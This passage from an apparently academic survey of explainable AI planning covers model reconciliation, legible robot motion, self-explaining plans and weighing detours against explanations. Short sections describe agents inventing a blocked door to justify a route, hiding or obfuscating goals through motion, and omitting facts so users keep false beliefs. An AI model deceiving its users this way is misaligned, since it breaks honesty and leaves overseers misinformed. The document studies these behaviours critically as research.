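Chakraborti and colleagues defend selective explanation by pointing out that people do it all the time. Doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. But patients usually know they are hearing a simplified account and can ask for more, whereas a user who hears one correction from a robot may think there are no others. The robot could avoid this by adding that it has left some differences out.

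Omission is at least milder than inventing an obstacle. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) presented survey participants with a case in which an agent makes up a blocked door because that justifies a detour faster than the true list of obstacles.

Monotonic explanations answer part of the objection. Nothing else in the agent's model can make the user withdraw approval of the plan, so the approval no longer depends on ignorance of those facts. They need not be much longer either. Chakraborti and colleagues compared explanation lengths on four problems in each of three standard planning domains, after randomly deleting parts of the user's model:

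| Domain | All differences | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Exploring with a rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Delivering packages | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

In the rover and delivery problems, the monotonic explanation was as long as the minimally complete one, so the user got the extra protection without having more to read. But finding it could take the agent much more computing time. For the rover, it took between 34 minutes and just over an hour, compared with less than two minutes for a minimally complete explanation. In the delivery problems, leaving facts out saved at most one correction, so the agent might as well have reported everything.

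But a monotonic explanation protects only the user's judgement of one plan. Suppose Fetch reports the torso rule and the tuck effect but not the arm rule. The user accepts the plan but thinks a crouch would work as well as a tuck. If they later drive the robot themselves, they may lower its torso, leave its arm out and tip it over. An agent that expects its user to make their own decisions should report the arm rule too, even though the user would accept its plan without it.

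### Users who lack the agent's vocabulary

Everything so far assumes that the agent and the user describe the task in the same terms. Many agents represent the task in a way that users wouldn't understand. For example, a program that learns to play a video game may represent each situation as the contents of the game's memory.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, build explanations out of the user's own concepts. One of their examples comes from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The method answers as follows:

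1. Collect concepts that the user finds relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", with examples of situations where each is true or false.
2. Train a classifier for each concept, a program that recognises whether the concept applies.
3. List the concepts, including negated ones such as "no skull on the left", that were false when walking left failed. Any of them could be the missing requirement.
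4. Simulate walking left from many similar situations. Whenever it succeeds, cross off every concept that was false at the time.
5. Report a concept that remains, in this case that there must be no skull on the left.

If no concept remains, the user's vocabulary can't express the reason, and the agent needs new concepts before it can explain. The same approach can explain why a possible move is a bad idea. In a modified version of the game, the character can attack the skull, but this costs at least 500 units, while the agent's entire plan costs 20.

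Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations using the user's own concepts can easily feed the user's existing biases about the task. Their method therefore estimates how likely each explanation is to be correct and can withhold those below a threshold. For one failed move, the method gave the correct explanation a probability of only 0.51, so a strict threshold would have withheld it. The probability was low because the concept was so common that its presence when the move succeeded was only weak evidence for the explanation.

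People found these explanations useful. Nineteen out of 20 students preferred a stated requirement over a shorter message that only pointed out the failed action. For explanations about cost, 16 out of 20 preferred the version that gave a reason over a plain list of costs.

In another test, students played a puzzle in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. When they made an invalid move, some read a description of the missing requirement, while others saw an image highlighting the parts of the screen an AI player would focus on. The 23 students with verbal explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, against 134 seconds for the 25 with images. The highlighted area always included the switch, but the images didn't show what to do with it. These results exclude another 12 participants who did not report looking at the explanation.

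An agent that explains itself this way constructs the explanation after choosing its plan. The explanation may describe the task correctly but not how the agent reached its decision, and Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book that some people might call this a lie too.

### Users who need a simpler account

Other users understand the agent's terms but know the task in less detail. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats such a user's model as an abstraction, a version of the agent's model with some facts removed. Every plan that works in the agent's model still seems to work in the abstraction, but so do some plans that would fail.

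One example is a Mars rover that returns to its lander before collecting a rock sample. Its operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. Sampling requires a battery level above 75 percent, and the rover can recharge only at the lander. The operator may also be unaware of other battery thresholds and storage limits, but the agent doesn't need to mention them. It looks for the smallest set of missing facts that makes the operator's alternative fail, and here the 75 percent rule is enough.

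An explanation that works for the least informed person who could have asked the question also works for better-informed people, so the agent does not need to know exactly what this operator knows. Finding the smallest such explanation is still NP-complete. The basic method also assumes the user's model is incomplete but contains nothing false. An operator who knows the battery rule but wrongly believes the rover has just recharged needs a different correction.

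The 2018 study also suggests that some users need help with the reasoning more than they need new facts. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already optimal on their own map. A 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route encouraged caution, but Chakraborti and colleagues also took the requests as a sign that people find it hard to compare routes.

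The agent can make the comparison easier by letting users name alternatives. It needs to show only that C(π\*, M′) ≤ C(π′, M′) for each alternative π′ they name, instead of ruling out every other plan. Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest splitting the task into smaller parts or giving an example. If a user asks why the robot didn't take a certain corridor, the robot can show a route that uses the corridor and has a higher cost. The example is easy to follow, but it doesn't prove that every route through the corridor is worse.

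## Informing the user through the action itself

An agent can also correct its user without sending a message, by choosing actions that reveal what it is doing or what it knows. If the commander sees the rescue robot drive through a spot where the old map shows a wall, the commander can tell that the map is wrong there.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

Research on this idea started with robot arms. Dragan and colleagues separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the distinction to handwriting. People scrawl in their diaries out of habit, but write a note more carefully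 if somebody else has to read it.

Their mathematics assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, meaning that it minimises some cost C, such as the length of its path. For a path ξ:

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

For legibility, suppose the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q. Let V_G(x) be the lowest cost of getting from x to a goal G, and P(G) the probability that the observer gave G beforehand. The observer then judges each goal by how much progress the robot has made towards it:

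P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

A path's legibility is the average probability that the observer gives the true goal G\* along the way:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so that early clues count for more.

A small example shows how the two scores conflict. A robot hand has to pick up one of two objects, both four units ahead, one a unit to the left and the other a unit to the right. Its target is the right-hand one, the observer initially thinks both equally likely, and cost is path length. When the hand has moved two units forward on the straight path to its target, it is 2.06 units from the right-hand object and 2.50 from the other. The observer's probability for the right-hand object is then 1/(1 + exp(2.06 − 2.50)), or 61 percent. The table compares this path with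 two that bend to the right before turning toward the object.

| Path | Length | Predictability, relative to the straight path | Observer's probability for the correct object, two units ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4.12 | 1 | 61% |
| Slight bend (1.5 units right at that point) | 4.56 | 0.65 | 76% |
| Wide swing (3 units right at that point) | 6.43 | 0.10 | 84% |

People would predict the straight path, but halfway along it they still can't tell which object the hand is reaching for. The slight bend makes the target much clearer and adds 11 percent to the distance. The wide swing adds far more distance but improves clarity by only another 8 percentage points.

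Whether predictability and legibility conflict depends on the scene. With a single object on the table, the straight path is both predictable and legible. The same is true for the middle object of three in a row, since a bend either way would suggest that the robot was reaching for a neighbour. The closer together the candidate objects are, the more the robot has to exaggerate its motion.

### Testing the two properties on people

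Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 online participants videos in which a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reached for one of two objects that stood close together. The reach was either straight or bent away from the wrong object. They cropped out the person's head so that the person's gaze wouldn't reveal the target.

Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. On average, they rated the straight reach 0.8 points higher than the bent one. Other participants didn't know the goal and stopped the video when they thought they had worked it out. They earned more points for answering correctly sooner, and none for a wrong answer. They averaged 6.75 points with the bent reach and 5.73 with the straight one, while random guessing would have earned about 2.5.

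Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2 percent of the variation in either score. For HERB, the straight reach was no more predictable than the bent one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to approach from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas depend on what the observer thinks is efficient for this particular robot, and people disagreed about that even for a simple reach.

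### When exaggeration confuses people

An agent that maximises the legibility score may never stop exaggerating. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, in a two-goal case like this one with a standard cost for smooth motion, bending the path further always raises the score. They therefore limited the cost, C[ξ] ≤ β. With β set to 5 in the example above, the robot could make the slight bend but not the wide swing.

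To find out where the limit should be, the researchers tested seven paths on 297 people, from a straight path to the most exaggerated one, at β = 320. Legibility rose until β = 40 and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall at the extreme, but it didn't. However, most people watching the most exaggerated path answered either almost at once or only near the end, so the researchers showed the first half of the movement to 90 new participants. At β = 320, participants were less confident about the goal than at β = 40, and more likely to think the robot was going for neither object.

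The formula can't represent that last thought, because it divides all the probability between the two objects.

### One observer, three measures

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, add the missing possibility. Their observer considers several models that the agent might have, which may differ in the goal or in anything else, plus an extra hypothesis M⁰: "it's none of these". M⁰ treats every possible behaviour as equally likely, and the observer starts out giving it a low probability. After seeing some behaviour τ, the observer updates all these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Three measures then come from the same calculation, up to scaling:

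- Explicability is 1 − P(M⁰ | τ), the probability that one of the models the observer had in mind is right.
- Legibility is P(θ = θ(Mᴬ) | τ), the probability that the observer gives to the true value of some part θ of the agent's model, such as its goal. Belief in M⁰ doesn't count towards it.
- Predictability is P(τ′ | τ), the probability that the observer gives to what the agent will in fact do next, τ′.

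In one example, a manager watches an office robot that can't turn back and thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail. A route that suits both errands is explicable, because it fits the manager's expectations, but it isn't legible, because it doesn't show which errand the robot is on. A route that makes sense only for coffee is both explicable and legible. If the robot goes somewhere odd that leaves only one way forward, the manager can easily predict its next moves but can't tell what it is trying to do.

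To see what M⁰ changes, suppose the manager assigns a probability of 0.49 to coffee, 0.49 to mail and 0.02 to M⁰. The robot wants coffee and can take either a direct route or a long detour that rules out mail completely.

| Route | Likelihood if coffee | If mail | If M⁰ | Probability of coffee without M⁰ | With M⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 91% | 91% |
| Long detour | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% | 20% |

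The detour would look like the perfect signal without M⁰, but when M⁰ is included, the manager mostly concludes that something else is going on. Legible behaviour therefore has to be explicable too, which limits exaggeration without anyone having to choose β.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, tested the prediction. Of 30 people who saw a roundabout route that left only coffee within reach, 27 said the robot was after neither coffee nor mail. Of 31 who saw the expected route, 28 correctly said coffee. Participants had reason to suspect another goal, since they were told that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture included a plant and a bin that nobody had mentioned. But real offices contain such objects too, so users there might suspect the same. A user who knows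 that the robot sometimes takes detours to communicate might be less likely to do so.

### Plans that explain themselves

Legible motion mostly reveals a goal, but the commander in the collapsed building needs facts. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, treat explaining as one more kind of action and let the planner mix it with the rest. They call the results self-explaining plans. To produce them, they translate both models into a single ordinary planning problem:

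1. For each fact p, add a second fact B(p), which is true when the user believes p.
2. For each difference between the two models' rules or goals, add a switch that records whether the agent has corrected it.
3. Merge the agent's and the user's versions of each action. The agent can use the merged action only if its real preconditions hold and the user also believes it is possible. The action then changes both the facts and the user's beliefs about them.
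4. For each correction, add an explanatory action that costs something and changes only what the user believes.
5. Where the user can see an ordinary action and draw a conclusion from it, add that conclusion to the action's effects.

The fifth step lets the robot correct the commander by acting. In this version of the building example, the commander wrongly thinks that a door is locked. The action of opening it has a conditional effect: the door opens if it is unlocked. After the translation, the same action also makes B(open) and B(unlocked) true. The commander expects the attempt to fail, but sees the door open and learns that it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't need to send a message about the lock.

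The commander also wrongly believes that one passage is clear and another is on fire. To take its best route, the robot has to correct both beliefs. The route through the door takes a little more effort but requires only one message, about the passage that has become blocked, so the planner selects it when messages carry a high penalty. The commander then still believes there is a fire and doesn't learn that a better route exists.

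The translation alone guarantees only that the user will think the plan possible. To make the plan also look like the best one, the planner checks each finished candidate against what the user would then believe and rejects it if the user would still see a better plan. Even with this check, the planner was mostly faster than earlier methods, which searched through possible corrections. It solved 39 of 75 test cases across five standard planning domains, while a simplified version of the older search solved 22.

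The door method works only if the commander is watching as the robot acts. If the robot proposes its plan in advance, the commander sees a route through a locked door and has good reason to reject it. The method also assumes that the robot knows everything the commander believes, and that someone has worked out what people will conclude from each action. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relying on simple conclusions, since an observer is unlikely to reason back through the whole plan.

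### What actions cost and what they leave out

Informative actions can take a lot of extra work. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, generate up to 200 plans for a task and pick the one that best reveals its goal to a simulated observer. With no penalty on plan cost, plans for stacking blocks became 2.4 times as legible but 6.2 times as long, because the agent could keep raising its score by repeating actions. In a campus-activities domain, plans became 1.3 times as legible and only 10 percent longer, while in an intruder-detection domain, legibility did not improve. A strong penalty on plan cost removed nearly all of both the extra length and the extra legibility.

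Their own rescue example shows how little such a plan may convey. The robot is heading for one of several rooms, and its commander's map shows no obstacles. To make its destination obvious, the robot drives over rough ground and avoids the other rooms. On the commander's screen, this is a sensible path to the right room. The commander learns where the robot is going, but nothing about the obstacles or the difficulty of crossing them. Legible motion can also be less safe. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the path passed much closer to an obstacle than people would expect.

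Reasons are harder to show than goals. A user who watches the Fetch robot tuck its arm won't learn from this that the robot would otherwise fall over, because the robot could demonstrate that only by falling.

Actions are better suited to showing the user what the agent thinks they want. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people with motor impairments who steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot predicts what they are reaching for and helps. If a tissue and a cup lie in roughly the same direction, an efficient movement doesn't show which one the robot has predicted, so the user has to keep steering even when the prediction is right, and notices a wrong prediction late.

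Their robot scores each small movement *a* by how much better it fits the guessed object θ\* than the next most plausible one:

L(*a*) = log π(*a* | θ\*) − max log π(*a* | θ), over all other objects θ

Here π(*a* | θ) is the probability that a user who wanted θ would move that way. The robot weighs this score against progress towards the object, and takes more control only when it is fairly sure of its guess and close to the object. In a simulation with 20 people and tests on a real arm with 15, users understood the robot's guesses better and had to steer less. In this set-up the agent, rather than the user, is often mistaken, and its motion lets the user correct it early.

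### Hiding a goal by the same method

An agent that can calculate which path reveals its goal can just as easily calculate which path hides it. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the formalism to deception. In the Bayesian account, the agent deceives by making P(Mᴬ | τ) as low as possible, and obfuscates by spreading the observer's belief over as many models as it can. Sreedharan and colleagues' book also covers plans that reveal a goal to one observer while hiding it from another. The user can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the conclusion it leads them to is true.

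By this definition, conforming can also be deceptive, because a plan that fits the user's false model reinforces it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that one might call this a white lie. They also describe a milder version, in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to the user's expectations.

### Software and language agents

Researchers have hardly applied legible action to software agents or language models. Recent work is still mostly about robots. For example, *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) builds predictability and legibility into a learned motion policy. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) studies teams of agents that choose actions to make their objectives clear.

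*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that informs an observer through words about its actions rather than through the actions themselves. It announces the planned actions that would reveal most about its intention, and on average these were the ones that directly bring about the goal. A coding assistant could similarly announce that it is about to switch environments without listing the files it will open on the way.

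The door example applies more directly to the assistant that knows the package is already installed. It could start by running a command that lists the package, in a window the programmer can see. The programmer would learn of the mistake from the output, much as the commander does from the open door, and would have evidence that a bare assertion doesn't provide. A programmer who reads only the final message would miss the correction.

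An assistant would also need to predict what people will conclude from its actions. Another language model might stand in for the user, but *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) found mixed results when models had to infer goals from actions. In one block-stacking problem, a model recognised the right goal after three moves that plainly built a tower. In another, it narrowed 21 possible goals to eight but missed the right one.

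## Weighing the cost of conforming against the cost of explaining

Conforming can require a long detour, while correcting can require the user to take in many facts, and which is worse varies by task. An agent that always conforms will sometimes clear a corridor full of rubble to avoid sending two more messages, while one that always explains its best plan will sometimes send a dozen messages to avoid a detour of a few steps. Supporters of balanced planning therefore reject both as general policies. They have the agent score each option by its detour and explanation combined, and pick the one with the lowest total.

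*Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019) presents a planner of this kind called MEGA. Earlier methods chose a plan and then looked for the shortest explanation of it, whereas MEGA chooses both together. This helps even an agent that will only follow an optimal plan. Suppose two routes are equally good, but one takes three corrections to justify and the other takes one. An agent that chooses a route before considering explanations may pick the one that needs three.

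### One score for the plan and the explanation

Write E for a set of corrections, |E| for the number of corrections in it, and Mᵁ + E for the user's model after hearing them. The agent looks for the plan π and corrections E that minimise

|E| + α · [C(π, Mᴬ) − C\*(Mᴬ)]

subject to two conditions:

1. C(π, Mᴬ) < ∞
2. C(π, Mᵁ + E) = C\*(Mᵁ + E)

The part in square brackets is the plan's extra cost over the agent's best possible plan. The number α sets how many corrections one unit of extra cost is worth. At α = 0.5, a detour that adds four units counts as much as two corrections.

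The conditions require that the agent be able to carry out the plan and that the plan look optimal to the user after the corrections. The agent therefore can't save effort by leaving the user puzzled. It has to change the plan or the user's expectations until they match.

In the collapsed building, the route through the rubble requires one message and has an extra cost x, so it scores 1 + αx. The route through the new openings requires three messages and has no extra cost, so it scores 3. The robot should clear the rubble when αx is less than 2. If x is 10, for example, the robot goes through the rubble when α is below 0.2 and through the openings when α is above 0.2.

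At α = 0, only the corrections count, so the agent picks the most explicable plan available. In the building, that plan is to take the rubble corridor, and the robot still has to send one message because it can't take the route the commander expects. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that earlier methods for explicable planning could not supply that message.

At the other extreme, setting α to the total number of differences between the two models makes the agent follow its best plan, as long as any detour adds at least one unit of cost. No explanation can be longer than a full list of the differences, so a detour can never save enough corrections to outweigh its weighted cost.

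Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the values in between with a version of a standard planning problem. A Martian has been spying on a Mars rover but knows only an older, more cautious model. The rover can photograph something from where it stands by simply taking the picture. The Martian expects it to collect and report a soil sample, empty its store, and collect and report a rock sample first. Conforming takes six actions instead of one, while explaining the rover's own plan can take six corrections. In three test problems, MEGA chose plans that were worse for the rover but needed little explanation when α was low. By α = 1, it had switched to the rover's best plans and the shortest explanations for them.

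### Searching for the best combination

MEGA searches through versions of the user's model, like the search for a minimally complete explanation. But because no plan is fixed in advance, each version of the model can suggest a new one:

1. Start with the user's model and no corrections.
2. Among the models not yet checked, take one that needs the fewest corrections.
3. Find the optimal plans in that model. Of those that the agent can carry out, take the one that costs the agent least and work out its score. Remember it if no earlier plan scored better.
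4. If that plan is also optimal in the agent's model, stop and return the plan with the best score so far.
5. Otherwise, apply each remaining correction separately, add the resulting models to the list, and go back to step 2.

In the building, the commander's uncorrected map yields only the expected route, which the robot can't take. After one correction, about the blocked passage, the rubble corridor is the best route on the map, so the search records it with a score of 1 + αx. No pair of corrections gives anything better. With all three, the route through the openings becomes optimal on the commander's map as well as the robot's, and the search stops and returns whichever of the two routes has the lower score.

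Stopping there is safe because the search goes through models in order, starting with those that need the fewest corrections. Any model it has not reached needs at least as many corrections as the current one, and no plan can have an extra cost below zero.

α affects the scores but not the order of the search or where it stops. An agent can therefore search once, keep the candidates and rescore them whenever α changes. If the radio link out of the building improves, making messages easier to send, the robot can switch to the openings without planning again.

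Step 3 takes a lot of computation because a model may have many optimal plans. In their experiments, Chakraborti and colleagues used a faster version that checks only the first optimal plan it finds in each model. If the agent can't carry out that plan, the search moves on to another model, even if another optimal plan in the same model would have worked. Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book that the resulting plan still looks optimal to the user, but the explanation may be longer than necessary.

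### Where the balance tips

The rescue experiment with the outdated maps gives some idea of how much α matters. On top of the optimal and explicable plans described earlier, it included balanced plans, which took one correction and had an average cost of 8.5 units. The scores follow from the averages:

| Kind of plan | Corrections | Plan cost | Extra cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 10.5α |
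| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | 1 + 3α |
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The explicable plan scores best when α is below about 0.13, the point where 10.5α equals 1 + 3α. The balanced plan is best from there up to 0.5, and the optimal plan is best above that.

These thresholds only illustrate the method, because the averages come from different problems (40 with explicable plans, 25 with balanced plans and 124 with optimal plans). A real robot compares plans for one map at a time, and the thresholds will differ from map to map.

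On some maps, a compromise is never the best choice. With the averages above, the explicable and optimal plans tie at α ≈ 0.24, where both score 2.5. A plan with one correction can beat them at that α only if its extra cost is below 6.3 units. If its extra cost were 7, one of the other two plans would score better at every value of α.

### How people responded to balanced plans

The 27 people who played the commander in that experiment each judged 12 maps. On six of them, the robot followed its own best plan. On the other six, it could follow either an explicable plan without an explanation or a balanced plan with a short one. Participants received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score. Each explanation lowered their score, so it made sense to ask for one only when unsure.

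Chakraborti and colleagues expected people to ask about balanced plans as often as about optimal ones, because a balanced plan looks right only after the robot explains it. Until then, it looks as wasteful on the old map as the robot's optimal plan. They expected fewer questions about explicable plans, which already look optimal on the old map.

The results matched both predictions. People asked about balanced and optimal plans at similar rates, and when a plan looked suboptimal on their map, they asked about it 75 to 80 percent of the time. They asked about explicable plans much less often, though still about a third of the time.

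The comparison rests on very little data, however, because it uses only the two maps that had both a balanced and an explicable plan. Of the 54 responses to those maps, 12 were to balanced plans and 13 to explicable ones, so "a third" means about four responses. With 12 responses, a request rate of around 75 percent could easily be off by 25 points in either direction. The study can show that explicable plans draw fewer requests than the others, but it could have missed a sizeable difference between balanced and optimal plans.

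If the similarity is real, it weakens the case for compromise. The commander has to stop and ask for an explanation under both the balanced and the optimal plan, and the balanced plan only makes that explanation shorter. Suppose the interruption adds a fixed penalty f, measured in corrections, to the scores of those two plans but not to that of the explicable plan. The explicable plan is then best up to α = (1 + f)/7.5 instead of 1/7.5. With f = 2, the balanced plan is best only between 0.4 and 0.5, and once f reaches 2.75, it is never best. A robot whose commander is busy directing an entire operation should perhaps either conform completely or follow its optimal plan and explain it.

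### How long the planning takes

Like the search for a minimally complete explanation, MEGA slows sharply as the number of differences grows. Chakraborti and colleagues measured the faster version of the search on three rover problems and three robot bartender problems. In the bartender problems, onlookers wrongly think the robot needs a free hand to pour or shake a drink.

| Differences between the models | Possible models | Rover | Bartender |
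|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1–8 seconds | 2–45 seconds |
| 7 | 128 | 6 seconds–2 minutes | 1–70 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1–18 minutes | 16–93 minutes |

The agent does this work before it acts, so it can give an explanation as soon as the user asks for one. But a rescue robot can't spend an hour and a half deciding whether to mention a blocked passage, and a collapsed building may differ from its old map in far more than ten places.

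Researchers are also looking for faster ways to explain a plan that is already fixed. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) observe in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most methods still search blindly through the possible models. They recast the problem as a two-player game. The leader chooses a limited number of corrections and carries out the agent's plan in the corrected model. The follower then tries to show that the plan failed or to find a shorter plan that works. If the follower can't do either, the corrections are a valid explanation.

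Sreedharan and Bercher tested this on 100 problems in which the models differed in five facts about the starting state. The contest method and a blind search both solved all 100 within the 30-minute limit. Depending on the problem, average times ranged from a fraction of a second to five and a half minutes for the contest method and from 2 to 50 seconds for the blind search. Neither method was always faster. They think the blind search did well because the shortest explanations were short, averaging between one and four corrections. If they are right, agents with a lot to explain will have the most trouble working out which corrections to leave out.

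Self-explaining plans treat messages as ordinary steps in a plan. *Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024) combines them with MEGA's trade-off, so that an ordinary planner can find the best trade-off while it builds the plan, without searching through the differences between the agent's model and the user's.

### Adding a cost for leaving the user puzzled

MEGA requires the plan to look optimal after the explanation. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues relax this by counting three costs:

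α · C(π, Mᴬ) + β · C(E) + γ · IE(π, Mᵁ + E)

C(E) is the cost of communicating the corrections, and IE measures how inexplicable the plan still looks to the user afterwards. Here α is instead the weight on the plan's total cost, and the ratio α/β now sets the trade-off between the cost of acting and the cost of communicating. Using the total cost instead of the extra cost does not change which plan is chosen, because the cost of the agent's best plan is the same for every candidate.

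Sreedharan and colleagues also describe two stricter versions:

- *Perfectly explicable plans* must have IE = 0, so the agent weighs only the cost of the plan against the cost of communicating. This is the problem that MEGA addresses.
- *Perfectly explicable optimal plans* must also be optimal for the agent, which leaves only the cost of communicating to minimise. The agent explains its best plan, or, if several are equally good, the one that is easiest to explain.

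The relaxed form lets the robot take a costlier route to avoid sending a message, as the version of the building with the unlocked door shows. Sreedharan and colleagues, in their paper on self-explaining plans, gave most of the robot's actions a cost of 10, going through a door a cost of 20 and clearing rubble a cost of 50. When a message cost 1, the robot took its best route and sent two messages. When a message cost 100, it went through the door and sent only the message about the blocked corridor. The door route costs 20 more than the best route but saves one message, so the robot switches to it once a message costs more than 20.

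They then replaced the requirement that the plan look optimal with a penalty for plans that don't. The robot took the same route through the door but no longer mentioned the blocked corridor, because this penalty was smaller than the penalty for sending a message. The commander sees the robot ignore what looks like a better route and never finds out why. Whether this is acceptable depends on how closely the penalty matches the trouble that the unexplained route causes the commander, which the experiment did not measure.

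Designers can also set message costs low enough that the agent never chooses a worse plan to avoid explaining. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that this works for plans that must look optimal, if all possible messages together cost no more than the difference between the lowest plan cost and the next lowest. If every action costs one unit, that difference is at least one, so with ten possible corrections, a cost of 0.1 each is low enough.

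The same approach can extend to other goals, such as predictability. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the agent could promise to do certain things in a certain order and leave the rest of its plan open. The user could then predict more of what the agent will do without hearing the whole plan.

### Whose costs count, and who sets the weights

MEGA uses the number of corrections as a proxy for both the agent's effort in sending them and the user's effort in understanding them. The two can differ a lot. A robot with a poor radio link may struggle to send three short facts that its commander could understand immediately. Conversely, a commander who receives the single fact that one passage has closed has to compare all the remaining routes to see why the rubble corridor is now the best.

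The number of corrections does not measure the user's effort to understand them. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, describe the gap between what a system and its user can infer as one of the core challenges in explaining AI decisions. Chakraborti and colleagues agree that the objective should include how hard it is for the user to analyse both the plan and the explanation.

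The designer also has to choose α. Its value depends on the units, so measuring plan costs in seconds instead of minutes means dividing α by 60 to get the same behaviour. It also depends on the user. Participants in the rescue experiment seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other and keener on explanations. A value of α chosen for the average participant might suit neither group.

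In an earlier version of the work, Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn α from its interactions with each user, for example how often they ask for explanations. But requests are an unreliable guide. When participants failed to ask about plans that looked suboptimal on their own maps, Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this mostly to limits on people's reasoning. An agent that learned from those participants could mistake their failure to notice a problem for a preference for fewer explanations, and then explain less to the people who most needed help.

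### A price for false beliefs

None of these objectives includes a penalty for false beliefs that the user still holds once the plan looks right. The robot that clears the rubble gets full credit for its short explanation, even though the commander still thinks two open passages are walls.

The simplest remedy is to charge a price λ, again measured in corrections, for every false belief that remains. If the user starts with D false beliefs and the agent corrects |E| of them, the score becomes

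|E| + α · [C(π, Mᴬ) − C\*(Mᴬ)] + λ · (D − |E|)

Each correction still adds 1 to the score but now also avoids a penalty of λ, so the net increase is 1 − λ. In the building, the rubble corridor leaves two false beliefs and scores 1 + αx + 2λ, while the route through the openings leaves none and still scores 3. Clearing the rubble is now better only when αx is less than 2(1 − λ). If clearing adds 10 units (x = 10) and λ is 0.5, the threshold for α falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

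The thresholds from the rescue experiment shrink by the same factor:

| Price of each false belief (λ) | Explicable plan best for α below | Balanced plan best for α up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

As λ approaches 1, the agent has less reason to avoid explaining its best plan. Above 1, a correction is worth making even when the plan does not need it, so the robot would report both openings whatever route it took, and the rubble corridor would lose its only advantage.

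Assigning the same penalty to every false belief is crude. The commander may need to know about an opening because rescuers could use it as a way out, while a mistake about a storeroom that nobody will enter hardly matters. With a separate penalty for each belief, the agent would correct those whose harm outweighs the effort of correcting them, and mention others only if the plan needs them.

Existing planning methods can already do some of this. The translation behind self-explaining plans tracks what the user believes about each fact, so it could add a penalty at the end of the plan for each important belief that is still wrong. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, draw on both epistemic planning, which deals with what agents know and believe, and planning with preferences, which scores plans on more than whether they reach a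 fixed goal.

Setting the penalty for each mistaken belief is the hard part, because the harm depends on what the user will do with the belief. The robot may not know that the commander is about to send a team in. For the gravest errors, a designer could set a limit instead of a penalty, as Hanni and colleagues did for lost reward. For instance, the robot could reject any plan that leaves the commander believing an unsafe floor will hold, however many messages the correction takes.

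## Whether the agent knows what the user believes, and who is mistaken

The robot in the collapsed building can count the messages each route needs because it knows exactly what the commander's map shows and where the rubble really is. Many agents know neither for certain. A robot in its place might be wrong about the map because another team has already sent the commander a newer one, or wrong about the rubble because it mistook a shadow for an opening.

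### Explaining a plan to a user whose beliefs are uncertain

An agent may know which of the user's beliefs it is unsure about. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati represent this with an annotated model, which separates what the user definitely believes from what the user may or may not believe and gives each uncertain item a probability p. With k uncertain items, the user could have any of 2ᵏ models. The probability of each model is the product of p for every uncertain item it includes and 1 − p for every one it leaves out.

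In their example, a search robot is unsure whether its commander thinks two paths are open, whether the commander thinks the robot can use its hands, and whether the commander knows that clearing rubble takes hands. That makes 16 possible models, and an explanation that works for one may fail for another. The robustness of an explanation E is the total probability of the models in which it works:

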